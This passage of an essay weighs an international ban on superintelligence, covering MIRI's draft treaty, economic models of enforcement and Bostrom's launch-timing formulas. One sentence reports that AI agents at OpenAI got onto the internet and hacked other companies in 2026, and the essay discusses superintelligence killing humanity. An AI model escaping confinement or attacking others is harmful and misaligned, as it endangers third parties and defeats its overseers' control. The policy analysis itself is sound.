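Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Their draft treaty would limit the size of training runs. It would also require each member to prevent work towards superintelligence within its borders and to help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to stop it elsewhere. Countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips and chip factories that could contribute to superintelligence. They modelled this on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but made it stricter. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons despite that treaty, whereas a ban on superintelligence would fail if even one were built.

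People could still build specialized systems, such as self-driving cars and tools for medical diagnosis. They could also keep using existing general models but, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), couldn't use more than 10²³ operations to train one further. The United States and China would initially run the agreement together, and each could veto major decisions.

To check compliance, governments would first find the world's AI chips, using sales records, electricity consumption, intelligence and tip-offs. Once the chips were in monitored buildings, inspectors would check whether they were running existing models or training new ones. Research would be harder to monitor, but Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Officials could interview them and protect whistleblowers. If a member suspected cheating, it could ask for a short-notice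 inspection. The treaty would permit attacks on a facility developing superintelligence, but only in an emergency or after other methods had failed.

The drafters made one large concession by not requiring the chips to be destroyed. A country that openly broke the agreement might be able to build superintelligence quickly, leaving little time to respond. If governments destroyed the chips and the factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but people would lose much of the benefit of today's AI.

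The halt has no fixed end date and could last decades. It might end once researchers had spent several years successfully solving AI safety problems and agreed that their methods would work for superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse, and perhaps a single, internationally monitored project to build the system. Members would review the treaty every three years. A country could leave with twelve months' notice, but the others could use that time to make sure it lacked the means to build superintelligence.

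Scher and colleagues don't promise that the treaty would last that long. They think it would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it in late 2025, but that further progress in AI could weaken it. Leaders might one day have to choose between the risk that a secret project succeeds and the risk of ending the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

### Buying time

Even if every dangerous technology will arrive eventually, Bostrom thinks it can help to "buy a little time". Suppose a new technology carries a 1% risk of catastrophe each month until a defence is ready. Delaying the technology by a month then removes about one percentage point of risk, as long as the defence isn't delayed too. Bostrom also argues that scientists who say someone else would make the discovery anyway are wasting their time if their work really doesn't affect when it happens.

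For AI, the delay might be considerable. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a system that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need only 10²⁴ in a little over four years, within the treaty's limit. A research ban that only halved the pace of improvement would extend this to more than eight years. However, progress can come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven by itself, so one leaked breakthrough of that size could shorten the delay by nearly two years.

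In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares note that there has been no large nuclear war in the eighty years since the invention of the atomic bomb, and say that another eighty years before superintelligence might well be enough. The comparison is less encouraging than they suggest, because a ban on superintelligence would be a complete failure if it let the technology spread as nuclear weapons have. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb only four years after the United States did, and nine countries now have nuclear weapons.

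### Norms and investment

A ban also changes what people want to do and what they can get funded. Yudkowsky and Soares admit in *Why a research ban?* that no law can stop a scientist from thinking about better algorithms at home. But they guess that making it illegal to publish such work would deter about 99.9% of people and nearly all corporations. If 20,000 people have the right skills, that would leave about 20, with little funding and the police looking for them. At present, large companies legally spend billions of dollars on the same work.

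The 99.9% figure is only a guess, but the argument is fairly strong for any technology that needs large teams and expensive equipment. It is much weaker for easy nukes, since 20 determined people with glass and batteries could destroy 20 cities. AI could move from the first category to the second if people could train it on ordinary computers.

Norms can also spread from one country to another. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, proposes in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026) that Britain ban superintelligence at home and then build a coalition for a global ban. A British ban alone would do little to delay superintelligence, because the leading developers are American and Chinese, so its main value would be as an example to other countries.

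A ban can occasionally encourage what it forbids by publicizing it. Bostrom thinks this may have happened with bird flu research, where a public argument about whether to publish some results drew more attention to them. The goal of building superintelligence is already well known, so a ban would reveal less, though a list of forbidden algorithms might still help someone who wanted to break the ban.

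### Whether visible danger makes states comply

Yudkowsky and Soares expect countries to comply if they understand that superintelligence would kill them too: "They don't want to die either." They think people who predict cheating imagine leaders who see a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of death. If leaders believed death was nearly certain, they would have no reason to cheat and good reason to help enforce the ban. A leader who disagreed would still face a group of powerful countries prepared to use force.

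This argument implies that a ban is more likely to hold when it is most needed. Suppose a technology has a 20% chance of being lethal, meaning that building it would certainly cause a catastrophe, and is otherwise safe. Accepting it therefore carries a 20% risk of catastrophe. In each row of the table, a ban has an average enforceability of 40%.

| Chance the ban holds if the technology is lethal | Chance the ban holds if it is safe | Risk of catastrophe | Chance of giving up a safe technology |
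|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 12% | 32% |
| 80% | 30% | 4% | 24% |
| 20% | 45% | 16% | 36% |

If enforceability is unrelated to danger, the ban cuts the risk from 20% to 12%. If countries comply more readily when the technology is lethal, the risk falls to 4%, and people are less likely to lose a safe technology. The risk depends only on whether the ban holds when the technology is lethal, so average enforceability is a poor guide to it.

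More dangerous technologies could also be harder to ban, as in the last row, where the risk falls only to 16%. Easy nukes are dangerous and hard to ban for the same reason, which is that anyone can make them. A more powerful AI system might also be more dangerous and more tempting to build.

Governments can respond to danger only if they see signs of it before it is too late. Suppose they keep the ban 95% of the time after a clear warning but only 20% of the time without one. If warnings appear in 80% of lethal cases and about 13% of safe ones, we get the second row of the table. But if warnings appear in only 20% of lethal cases, the ban holds 35% of the time when the technology is lethal, and the risk of catastrophe is 13%. That risk is slightly higher than it would be if enforceability were unrelated to danger.

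Understanding the danger may not be enough either. Both superpowers accepted during the Cold War that nuclear weapons might destroy them, yet Bostrom notes that decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that nuclear weapons benefit their owner as long as nobody uses them, whereas superintelligence would kill its owner. This works only if death is close to certain. Bostrom imagines that careful calculations in the 1940s had shown a 1% chance that a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and that settling the question would have taken ten more years. The Manhattan Project's leaders might still have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first.

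Abecassis, who helped draft the treaty, compares it to a military alliance and gives examples of former enemies who united against an urgent common threat. But an invading army is usually much easier to recognize than a dangerous AI system, and people still disagree about AI even after some alarming incidents. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet and hacked other companies. Yudkowsky and colleagues say the public learned only in August how serious this had been. That September, the news site Zeteo published Soares's essay *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (2026) alongside one by a critic who doubts such warnings.

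Political interest in a ban grew. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on bills in the United States and Britain. World leaders at the United Nations called for more coordination, and *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) welcomed those calls but asked for practical solutions. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urged governments not to wait for another warning. A worldwide ban is still a long way off, and it may take a much worse incident to get one. In November, *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) recommended lobbying the US federal government for a pause or a slowdown if an incident about ten times as severe happened within six months.

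Waiting for such an incident is risky, because the first clear sign of danger might be the catastrophe itself. Scher and colleagues add that a ban becomes harder to enforce once somebody has trained a dangerous system, because governments would then have to control its use as well as the training of new ones. They want a treaty ready in advance so that leaders can adopt it quickly if a crisis changes their minds.

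## The case against bans that may not hold

Someone can agree that a technology is very dangerous and still oppose banning it. In the basic model, this person thinks *F*, the chance of avoiding catastrophe if a ban fails, is far below *A*, the chance of avoiding it if the technology is accepted. A failed ban might leave the technology to worse people, and enforcing the ban might itself do serious harm. Economists have worked out part of this argument in detail for illegal drugs.

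### How enforcement affects an illegal market

*The Market for Illegal Goods* (Becker, Murphy and Grossman, 2006) models drug suppliers who compete, so the price settles at the cost of supplying a unit. A ban raises that cost because suppliers have to hide, lose some shipments to the police, and sometimes go to prison. They also can't enforce contracts in court, and they may have to use inefficient methods because they are harder to detect.

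Suppose a unit costs *c* to supply legally and a supplier spends another *v* on avoiding detection. The police seize a fraction *p* of the units, and the punishment is as bad for the supplier as losing *z* for each unit seized. To break even, suppliers must charge

price = (*c* + *v* + *pz*) / (1 − *p*)

If *c* and *v* are $10 each, the police seize 20% of units, and the punishment is equivalent to $60 per unit, the price is $40. Without the ban it would be $10.

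How much less people then buy depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the amount bought for each 1% change in price. Good data on illegal drugs are scarce, but Becker and colleagues find that estimates centre on about −½. At that elasticity, quadrupling the price halves consumption. If users bought 100 units at $10, they buy 50 at $40, and their total spending rises from $1,000 to $2,000. Suppliers make no profit on average, so that spending covers what they put into production and evasion and what they lose to seizures and punishment. The ban has halved consumption but doubled the resources the trade uses up, before counting the cost of the police. If the elasticity were −2, users would buy only about 6 units and spend $250, so enforcement would reduce both consumption and the resources used.

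Becker and colleagues conclude from this that if demand is inelastic (an elasticity between 0 and −1) and an extra unit still benefits society on balance, the best amount of enforcement is none. This is true even if catching suppliers costs the government nothing. At an elasticity of −½, enforcement can be worthwhile only if the drug does more than twice as much harm to others as it is worth to its users.

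A tax can raise the price without this waste, because the money goes to the government. Some producers might go underground to avoid the tax, so the government still has to threaten punishment. If it keeps the penalties that made illegal drugs cost $40 and taxes legal ones at $29, legal suppliers can charge $39 and drive the illegal ones out of business. People then consume about as much as they did under the ban. When demand is inelastic, the best tax would be higher than this and would reduce consumption more than the best-run ban, because it avoids the growing waste that comes with enforcement. This result assumes that the government can set whatever punishments it needs, and that making a drug illegal doesn't by itself put many people off. Becker and colleagues say the evidence on the second point is unclear.

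### Whether the result applies to catastrophic technologies

Supporters of a ban on a catastrophic technology can accept all of this, because the model allows bans on goods whose social value is sufficiently negative. Suppose a company expects to earn $1 trillion from a system with a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people. At the standard value of $10 million a life, the expected harm is $800 trillion, far more than twice the company's benefit. Opponents could reply that the technology would also prevent other catastrophes, so its social value is positive. The model can't settle that disagreement, because social value is one of its inputs.

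Some of the model's advice also fails for such technologies. Becker and colleagues recommend directing enforcement at small, young and financially weak suppliers, since pursuing the most efficient ones does little to raise the price. That makes sense for drugs, where the harm grows with the amount people use. But if one successful maker is enough to cause a catastrophe, following this advice would mean ignoring the makers most likely to succeed. A tax is also unsuitable, because it lets anyone who can pay go ahead. When social value is negative and enforcement is free, the best legal output in the model is zero, which a tax can achieve only if it is too high for anyone to pay.

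The point about inelastic demand is more relevant. A company that wants a technology for profit may give up if the cost rises enough, but a government that thinks its survival depends on a weapon may spend almost any amount to get it. Tougher enforcement might mainly make that government spend more on hiding its work. Becker and colleagues find that persuading people not to want a good is particularly useful alongside a ban, because lower demand saves on enforcement. This supports the idea that norms among scientists and investors could prevent some development that police can't.

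A ban can also change who makes the technology. Under alcohol prohibition in the United States, most legal producers left the business, and firms better at evading or bribing the police took their place. If people who are good at hiding a dangerous technology are also careless with it, a ban lowers *F*. The drug model doesn't include this effect on safety, but for a catastrophic technology it could matter more than the wasted money.

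### Whether a simple ban is easier to enforce

The economists Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer defend bans on the grounds that they can be easier to enforce. As Becker and colleagues summarize their argument, finding a forbidden good usually proves a violation, whereas it can be hard to prove that someone failed to pay a tax. Suppose a country forbids laboratories to keep smallpox. An inspector who finds one vial has proved a violation, and so has a cleaner who photographs it. If laboratories could keep some smallpox under licence, the inspector would have to count the vials and check the paperwork, and the cleaner might not realize that anything was wrong. A simple ban may therefore be enforceable where a more precise rule isn't, though it also stops some harmless work.

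Becker and colleagues reply that governments also have to catch and punish violators, who spend money to avoid this, and that a ban is often the more expensive policy once these costs are counted. For AI, much depends on how simple the ban is to enforce. Inspectors can enforce the draft superintelligence treaty's limit of 16 unmonitored chips by counting them. The treaty's rules on training are harder to check, because the same chips can carry out permitted or forbidden runs.

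Uncertainty gives another reason to prefer a strict limit. Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities*, imagines an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. The government could offer airlines a price per flight, but it wouldn't know how many they would provide, and too few would be a disaster. Ordering the flights directly would cost more than necessary but would guarantee the number. Weitzman derives an approximate formula for the advantage of setting a price over setting a quantity:

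advantage of a price = σ²(*B*″ + *C*″) / (2*C*″²)

Here σ² measures the regulator's uncertainty about the cost of an extra unit. *C*″ is how quickly that cost rises as output grows, and *B*″, which is negative, is how quickly the benefit of an extra unit falls. A quantity rule is better when the benefit falls faster than the cost rises. If the first success with a technology causes the whole catastrophe, nearly all the benefit of restraint comes from preventing that one success. This is an extreme case of the condition Weitzman described.

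Kaplow and Shavell object that Weitzman's argument assumes a fixed tax rate. A tax that rises with the harm, or that the government adjusts as it learns more, would do better than a limit. This is a good objection for most pollution, but it doesn't work for extinction, because nobody could pay such a tax and no government would be left to collect it.

But a limit guarantees safety only if it applies directly to whatever causes the harm. *Climate Change Catastrophes* (Pizer, 2003) simulated a world economy in which damage rises steeply once warming passes three degrees. In one version, three degrees costs 1.3% of world output and six degrees costs 45%. Even with such thresholds, the best limit on emissions was never more than 10% better than the best tax, and both were far better than doing nothing. A limit on emissions doesn't fix the temperature, since in Pizer's model doubling the carbon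 dioxide in the atmosphere could eventually cause anything from about 1.5 to 4.4 degrees of warming. A limit on computing power has the same weakness, because nobody knows how much computation it takes to train a dangerous AI system.

### How a pause could backfire

In his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause in AI development, or a campaign for one, could do harm. He considers them plausible but doesn't estimate how likely they are.

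Several objections involve work moving to more dangerous makers. Developers might continue in secret or in the least cooperative countries. If a ban exempts national security, the work might move from companies to the military, where Bostrom expects more emphasis on destructive uses, less public oversight and perhaps less competent work on safety. An exemption lowers *e* by leaving some makers free to build, and the shift to more dangerous makers lowers *F*. In the main example, raising the technology risk under a failed ban from 20% to 30% would raise the break-even enforceability from 63% to 77%.

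Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in November 2026 that pausing AI was infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build it first. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replies that the United States should pause right away, try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China, and resume as slowly as it safely can if China insists on racing. This plan would limit the damage to *F*, since the United States would try not to lose its lead. It depends on the United States recognizing in time that negotiations have failed.

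A pause might also come too early and seem pointless, or campaigners might demand one, fail to get it, and lose credibility when no catastrophe follows. Either would lower *e* for a later ban. In the main example, a fall in *e* from 70% to 50% would put the later ban below break-even.

The 2023 campaign for a six-month pause in training the largest AI models is a partial test of whether a failed campaign discredits the idea behind it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, most people expected companies to need more than six months to prepare their next big model anyway. The companies didn't pause, and no catastrophe followed. Yet in July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI down. The idea evidently remained respectable, though the failed campaign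 may have done some damage that rapid progress in AI later outweighed. One of the signatories warns that a badly implemented slowdown could make things worse.

A pause might also end with a sudden jump in what AI can do. Even if companies stop training larger models, chips may keep getting faster and researchers may keep finding better algorithms. Once the pause ends, developers could use all of this progress at once. This unused potential is called an overhang, and it lowers *F* when a ban fails late, because safety researchers would have less time to study each new generation of systems. In Bostrom's extreme case, the pause lasts until people can run dangerous AI on consumer hardware, and then *e* falls close to zero.

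AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a restriction leads to a jump in capability only if it ends suddenly or people evade it, and if developers can catch up with where they would otherwise have been. Suppose AI's capability, on some measure, would have doubled every year, but a pause halts progress for three years. If developers catch up immediately afterward, capability rises eightfold in one step. If they resume at the old pace, there is no jump, and the pause has only delayed progress by three years.

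*Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* searches for historical cases, and a comment there concludes that overhang is uncommon, which is somewhat reassuring. Land speed records partly fit the pattern of overhang, and the US navy may have experienced something similar between the world wars. These comparisons are weak, though, and *Cruxes for overhang* expresses doubt that any great historical analogue exists. A ban that also covers research, as the draft superintelligence treaty does, should leave a smaller overhang than one that covers only training.

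Finally, a temporary halt might become permanent. Bostrom compares this to someone who has decided to swim but keeps hesitating at the edge of the cold water. Each time the launch date arrives, leaders may prefer to wait a little longer. This could happen without anyone being inconsistent. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, they can wait a few more decades, and by then a new group with the same reasons for delay will have replaced them. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this, but he is more worried about an international body with broad control over timing. A tightly enforced worldwide ban would leave nowhere for development to continue.

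A permanent halt lowers *H*, because people stay exposed to background risk for longer. In the main example, a ban that holds for fifty years gives a 94% chance of avoiding catastrophe, compared with 88% under acceptance. If the ban lasted two hundred years and background risk continued at the same rate, the chance would be about 81% with the ban and 83% under acceptance. Even a ban that never fails can therefore be worse than acceptance if it lasts long enough.

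Some of Bostrom's other concerns apply whether or not a ban holds. A pause might cause a recession that makes people more hostile to each other, or accusations of cheating might start a conflict. Either would lower both *H* and *F*. A campaign might also lead AI companies to close ranks and push safety researchers aside. This could happen even if no ban passed, so it would lower *A* as well. But Bostrom allows that a failed campaign might bring in more money for safety research as a more acceptable alternative.

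### The danger of enforcing a ban too well

Surveillance strong enough to stop anyone from making a banned technology could also keep a tyrant in power. The economist Bryan Caplan fears that exaggerated worries about doomsday could lead countries to form a world government that becomes totalitarian. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, Caplan sees fascism and communism as movements that demanded great sacrifices to avert a grave danger. A campaign to prevent extinction could make the same demand, even if the danger is real.

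Past totalitarian regimes didn't last very long. Caplan (Econlib, 2005) notes that military defeat ended Hitler's after less than thirteen years. A totalitarian world government would have no foreign rivals to defeat it. 80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism* describes how new technology might weaken the other forces that have brought such regimes down. Surveillance could help a dictator crush resistance, and an AI system could keep pursuing the dictator's goals after his death.

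A few people have tried to estimate this risk. In a post for Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that address global problems, puts the chance of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century below 1%. Its calculation assumes that if stable totalitarianism were possible and a dictator tried to establish it, he would have only a 5% chance of succeeding. Caplan's 5% is about 0.5% per century if spread evenly over a thousand years, so the two estimates, both largely guesswork, are closer than they look.

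Both estimates measure the total risk of lasting tyranny, not how much a ban would add to the danger. In the main example, a ban that is certain to hold is worse than acceptance only if enforcement adds more than about 7% to the risk of catastrophe, which is much higher than either estimate. But the estimates cover many possible futures, most of which presumably have no worldwide surveillance system. The risk could be far higher in a world that had built one.

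A ban on advanced AI could also make lasting tyranny less likely. 80,000 Hours thinks most plausible routes to such tyranny, and possibly all of them, rely on advanced AI, so a ban would take away a dictator's most useful tool unless the enforcers kept it for themselves. Some people who want to slow AI down are also trying to prevent a concentration of power. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, to delay superintelligence until 2040 while spreading power across more companies and countries.

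How much surveillance a ban needs depends on the technology. If every maker needs something rare and conspicuous, such as enriched uranium or thousands of AI chips, inspectors can monitor that and leave everyone else alone. Bostrom suggests that during a short pause, inspectors could verify that the biggest American and Chinese AI centres were idle. This would be far less intrusive than the cameras he imagined everyone wearing to prevent easily made weapons. Caplan's warning is therefore a much better argument against banning something anyone could make at home than against banning large data centres.

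This reply works only while the bottleneck lasts. The draft superintelligence treaty already goes beyond counting chips by having officials interview researchers. If better algorithms eventually let small groups train dangerous systems on ordinary computers, governments would have to accept a lower *e* or watch far more people. They might gradually turn a narrow ban into a lockdown, since each increase in surveillance would seem small compared with the catastrophe it was meant to prevent. Anyone who supports the narrow ban but not the lockdown should decide in advance how much surveillance would be too much.

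## The case for acceptance when other catastrophes threaten

In the basic model, even a ban that was certain to hold would be a mistake if background risk were high and the technology would lower it enough. People who argue for acceptance on these grounds point out that going without the technology is also risky.

### The comparison with risky surgery

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to heart surgery. He objects to the comparison critics often make with Russian roulette because it treats the alternative as safe. A heart patient who forgoes surgery faces only a small risk on any given day, but the risk adds up until the patient dies, probably within months. In Bostrom's view, everyone alive is in a similar position, since about 170,000 people die every day and everyone else will die within a few decades.

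His simplest model counts only years of life for people who are alive now. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence works, Bostrom assumes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That is about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence kills everyone immediately with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy when

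(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

Bostrom also gives a general formula. Let *m*₀ and *m*₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ the quality of life before and after. Launching immediately is then better than never launching if

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁) / (*q*₁*m*₀)

The 97% figure depends heavily on the life expectancy of 1,400 years. If success raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the cut-off would be 33%, or 67% if life after the launch were also twice as good.

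It is also more useful to ask how long to wait than whether to launch now or never, because a ban can be temporary. The draft superintelligence treaty, for example, would let members end the halt once they agreed that they could build the technology safely.

### When to stop waiting

Bostrom cites a simple timing model that Binder published in 2021. It looks at the survival of humanity instead of individual lifespans. Suppose background risk runs at a constant rate *d* per year and a successful launch ends it. Technology risk starts at *p*₀ and falls at a rate *r* as safety research advances, so after *T* years it is *p* = *p*₀e^(−*rT*). Humanity has to survive both the wait and the launch:

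chance of survival = e^(−*dT*) × (1 − *p*)

Waiting a little longer lowers technology risk at a rate of *rp* per year. It also loses *d*(1 − *p*) per year, because a catastrophe during the wait makes a difference only if the launch would have gone well. Waiting pays as long as *rp* is larger than *d*(1 − *p*). The two are equal when

*p* = *d* / (*d* + *r*)

If technology risk falls by 10% a year, this threshold is about 1% when the background risk is 0.1% a year and about 9% when it is 1% a year.

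*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* includes a guess that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. If the initial risk is 50%, Binder's rule implies waiting about 39 years at the lower background risk and 17 years at the higher one. Humanity's chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe would then be about 95% or 77%, respectively, compared with 50% if it launched the superintelligence immediately.

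So the risk of abstaining isn't enough to justify acceptance, because it can equally well justify a ban that lasts for decades. The model does rule out never launching the technology, since a constant background risk eventually makes a catastrophe almost certain. But that can take a long time. At a risk of 0.1% a year, the average wait is 1,000 years.

Someone who expects slow progress on safety has less to gain from each year of waiting. If technology risk falls by 1% a year and background risk is also 1% a year, the threshold for launching is a technology risk of 50%, so a person who starts at that level should launch at once. With a background risk of 0.1%, the threshold is 9%, and technology risk would take about 170 years to fall that far from 50%.

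### Timing the launch for people now alive

Bostrom's own timing model leads to almost the same rule. It maximizes the remaining years of life of people now alive, so ordinary deaths take the place of catastrophes:

*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

A life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to a death rate of 2.5% a year. This is much higher than most estimates of the yearly risk to civilization, so the threshold is also much higher. The table applies both rules, with technology risk starting at 50% and falling at 10% a year.

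| What the launch date is meant to maximize | Technology risk at launch | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Survival of humanity, background risk 0.1% a year | 1% | 39 years |
| Survival of humanity, background risk 1% a year | 9% | 17 years |
| Years of life for people now alive | 19% | 9 years |
| The same, discounting future years by 3% a year | 16% | 12 years |
| The same with discounting, if life after launch is twice as good | 26% | 7 years |

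Discounting favours a longer wait because it reduces the value of the distant centuries that a launch might add. If life after a launch would be much better, though, someone who discounts the future wants that life to start soon. Even then, with 3% discounting, the threshold stays below about 36% however good life becomes, because people have to survive the launch to enjoy it.

Bostrom also allows that an extra decade may be worth less to someone who already expects to live for centuries. Few people, for example, would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. Accounting for this diminishing value makes the best launch date later, but not dramatically.

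A more elaborate version separates the time before anyone can build such a system from the time afterwards. Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest in the first weeks or months after researchers have the system to study, remain fast for about another year, and then slow down. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully. An early ban would delay development while safety research is less productive and before tests could show how dangerous the system is.

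Assuming a constant death rate probably makes Bostrom's recommended waits too short. If 170,000 of eight billion people die each day, the current rate is about 0.8% a year, not 2.5%. The average person does have decades left, but relatively few of the deaths happen in the next few years. Using the current rate in the formula lowers the threshold from 19% to between 6% and 7%. The threshold would rise again as the people now alive grew older, so the correction matters most for waits of a decade or two, which are usually not worthwhile in Bostrom's model.

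Bostrom warns that his analysis "does not on its own imply particular policy recommendations". He assumes in his models that a single planner can set the launch date. Real governments could only try to delay it, and a badly run pause might cause the harms described in the previous section.

### Estimates of background risk

The strength of the case for acceptance depends largely on *d*. For natural disasters, the historical record provides some evidence. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that the natural risk of human extinction is below one in 870,000 a year, based on past large natural catastrophes and the survival of other mammal species. There is no comparable record for engineered diseases or future weapons, so estimates of those risks rely on judgment.

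In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord judged that the chance of an existential catastrophe this century was 10% from AI and 0.01% from natural causes. The AI figure assumes that people will work hard to reduce the danger. Risks other than AI add up to about 9%, nearly all from engineered pandemics and other future technologies. Spread evenly over the century, that is about 0.09% a year.

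The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from which Clancy took the pathogen forecasts mentioned earlier, tried to improve on individual judgment. In 2022 it brought together 169 people, a mix of experts on particular dangers and "superforecasters" with a good record on short-term questions. They made forecasts, debated them in teams and then revised them. The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the experts gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, while the superforecasters gave 9% and 1%. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that discussion did not bring the two groups to agreement.

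The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a different panel in May and June 2026 for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The median expert gave a 15% chance that a catastrophe from any cause would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100 if AI progress was rapid.

The next table converts these forecasts to yearly rates and puts them into Binder's rule, with technology risk again falling at 10% a year.

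| Forecast | Chance | Yearly rate | Launch threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, existential catastrophe this century, excluding AI | 9% | 0.09% | 0.9% |
| Tournament experts, catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.29% | 2.8% |
| Tournament superforecasters, catastrophe by 2100 | 9% | 0.12% | 1.2% |
| Tournament experts, extinction by 2100 | 6% | 0.08% | 0.8% |
| Tournament superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
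| 2026 experts, catastrophe by 2100 with rapid AI progress | 15% | 0.22% | 2.1% |

All the thresholds are below 3%, even though every row except Ord's overstates background risk by including catastrophes caused by AI. If humanity's survival is what matters and safety research makes steady progress, these forecasts support waiting until the technology is quite safe. Launching at a technology risk of 10% would be justified only if background risk were about 1.1% a year, which adds up to a 67% chance of catastrophe in a century.

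It is hard to know how far to trust any of the forecasts. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* finds that some combined forecasts of existential risk differ by more than a factor of ten. A good record on short-term questions doesn't help much in choosing between forecasters either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examined the first 38 tournament questions with known answers. The experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy was unrelated to how much long-term risk they expected. Both groups underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. These results give little reason to prefer either group, though Clancy leans towards the superforecasters' lower estimates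 of danger.

Background risk may not be constant either. The experts put the chance of an engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity at about 1% by 2030, 8% by 2050 and only about 10% by 2100. They therefore seem to expect most of the danger between 2030 and 2050, at roughly 0.3 percentage points a year. The superforecasters' figures for the same years, 0.25%, 1.5% and 4%, imply a steadier risk. If the experts are right, a ban on a technology that could protect against pandemics would do the most harm in the next few decades, and waiting would be much less dangerous after that.

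### Whether the technology would reduce the other risks

Binder's rule assumes that a successful launch ends background risk. If the launch only lowers that yearly risk from *d* to *d*′, a planner who wants humanity to survive to some fixed date should use *d* − *d*′ in place of *d*. With a background risk of 1% a year and technology risk falling at 10% a year, a technology that removes half the background risk has a threshold of about 5% instead of 9%. The planner should never launch a technology for the sake of survival if it raises background risk overall, though it might still have other benefits.

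Bostrom thinks superintelligence could counter new bioweapons and help governments avoid wars. He also worries that AI just short of that level could make bioweapons easier to produce, fill the sky with autonomous drones, or raise the stakes between rival countries enough to start a major war. The danger from bioweapons is plausible because, according to research Clancy cites, the main obstacle has been the difficulty of the laboratory work, not access to materials. An AI system that taught people to do that work would make it less of an obstacle.

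The 2026 forecasts give little sign that experts expect AI to remove the other dangers. With rapid progress, the experts put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 10%, which leaves about 5 percentage points for everything else. With slow progress, they put it at 2% and attribute roughly 30% of the total risk to AI, which implies a total of about 7% and again leaves about 5 points for everything else. This comparison is rough, because medians don't subtract exactly and some forecasters thought AI would play a part in almost any future catastrophe. But if the experts thought advanced AI would prevent many wars and pandemics, one would expect the remainder to be clearly smaller when progress is rapid.

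In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, which is fairly close to what the draft superintelligence treaty would allow. The forecasts therefore give some support to a ban that succeeds in stopping AI at about that level. They provide less evidence about how dangerous a failed ban would be.

A technology might also raise other risks in its early forms and reduce them later. A ban imposed between those stages could leave people with AI that helps attackers but without the more advanced AI that would help defenders. In the main example from the basic model, background risk was 5% under a ban that held, and the break-even enforceability was 63%. If the ban leaves weaker systems in use and they raise background risk to 8%, the break-even enforceability rises to about 77%. Restricting those weaker systems too, and thereby cutting background risk to 3%, would lower it to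 about 56%. But the broader ban would probably be harder to enforce, because many more people can build and run the weaker systems.

Governments could also make waiting safer by reducing background risk through measures such as better vaccines and early detection of new diseases. Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence if people became confident that ordinary medical research would soon cut age-related decline by 90%, because most people now alive could then expect to live to see superintelligence.

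### Growth and the "time of perils"

Trammell and Aschenbrenner apply a similar argument to technological progress as a whole. In their simplest model, each level of technology *A* carries a yearly risk δ(*A*), and civilization passes through the levels in order. The total risk it accumulates is

*X* = ∫ δ(*A*) / *Ȧ* d*A*

where *Ȧ* is the speed of progress at each level. The chance of surviving indefinitely is e^(−*X*). Passing through a dangerous range of technology twice as fast halves the risk accumulated there, even though the yearly risk may rise sooner.

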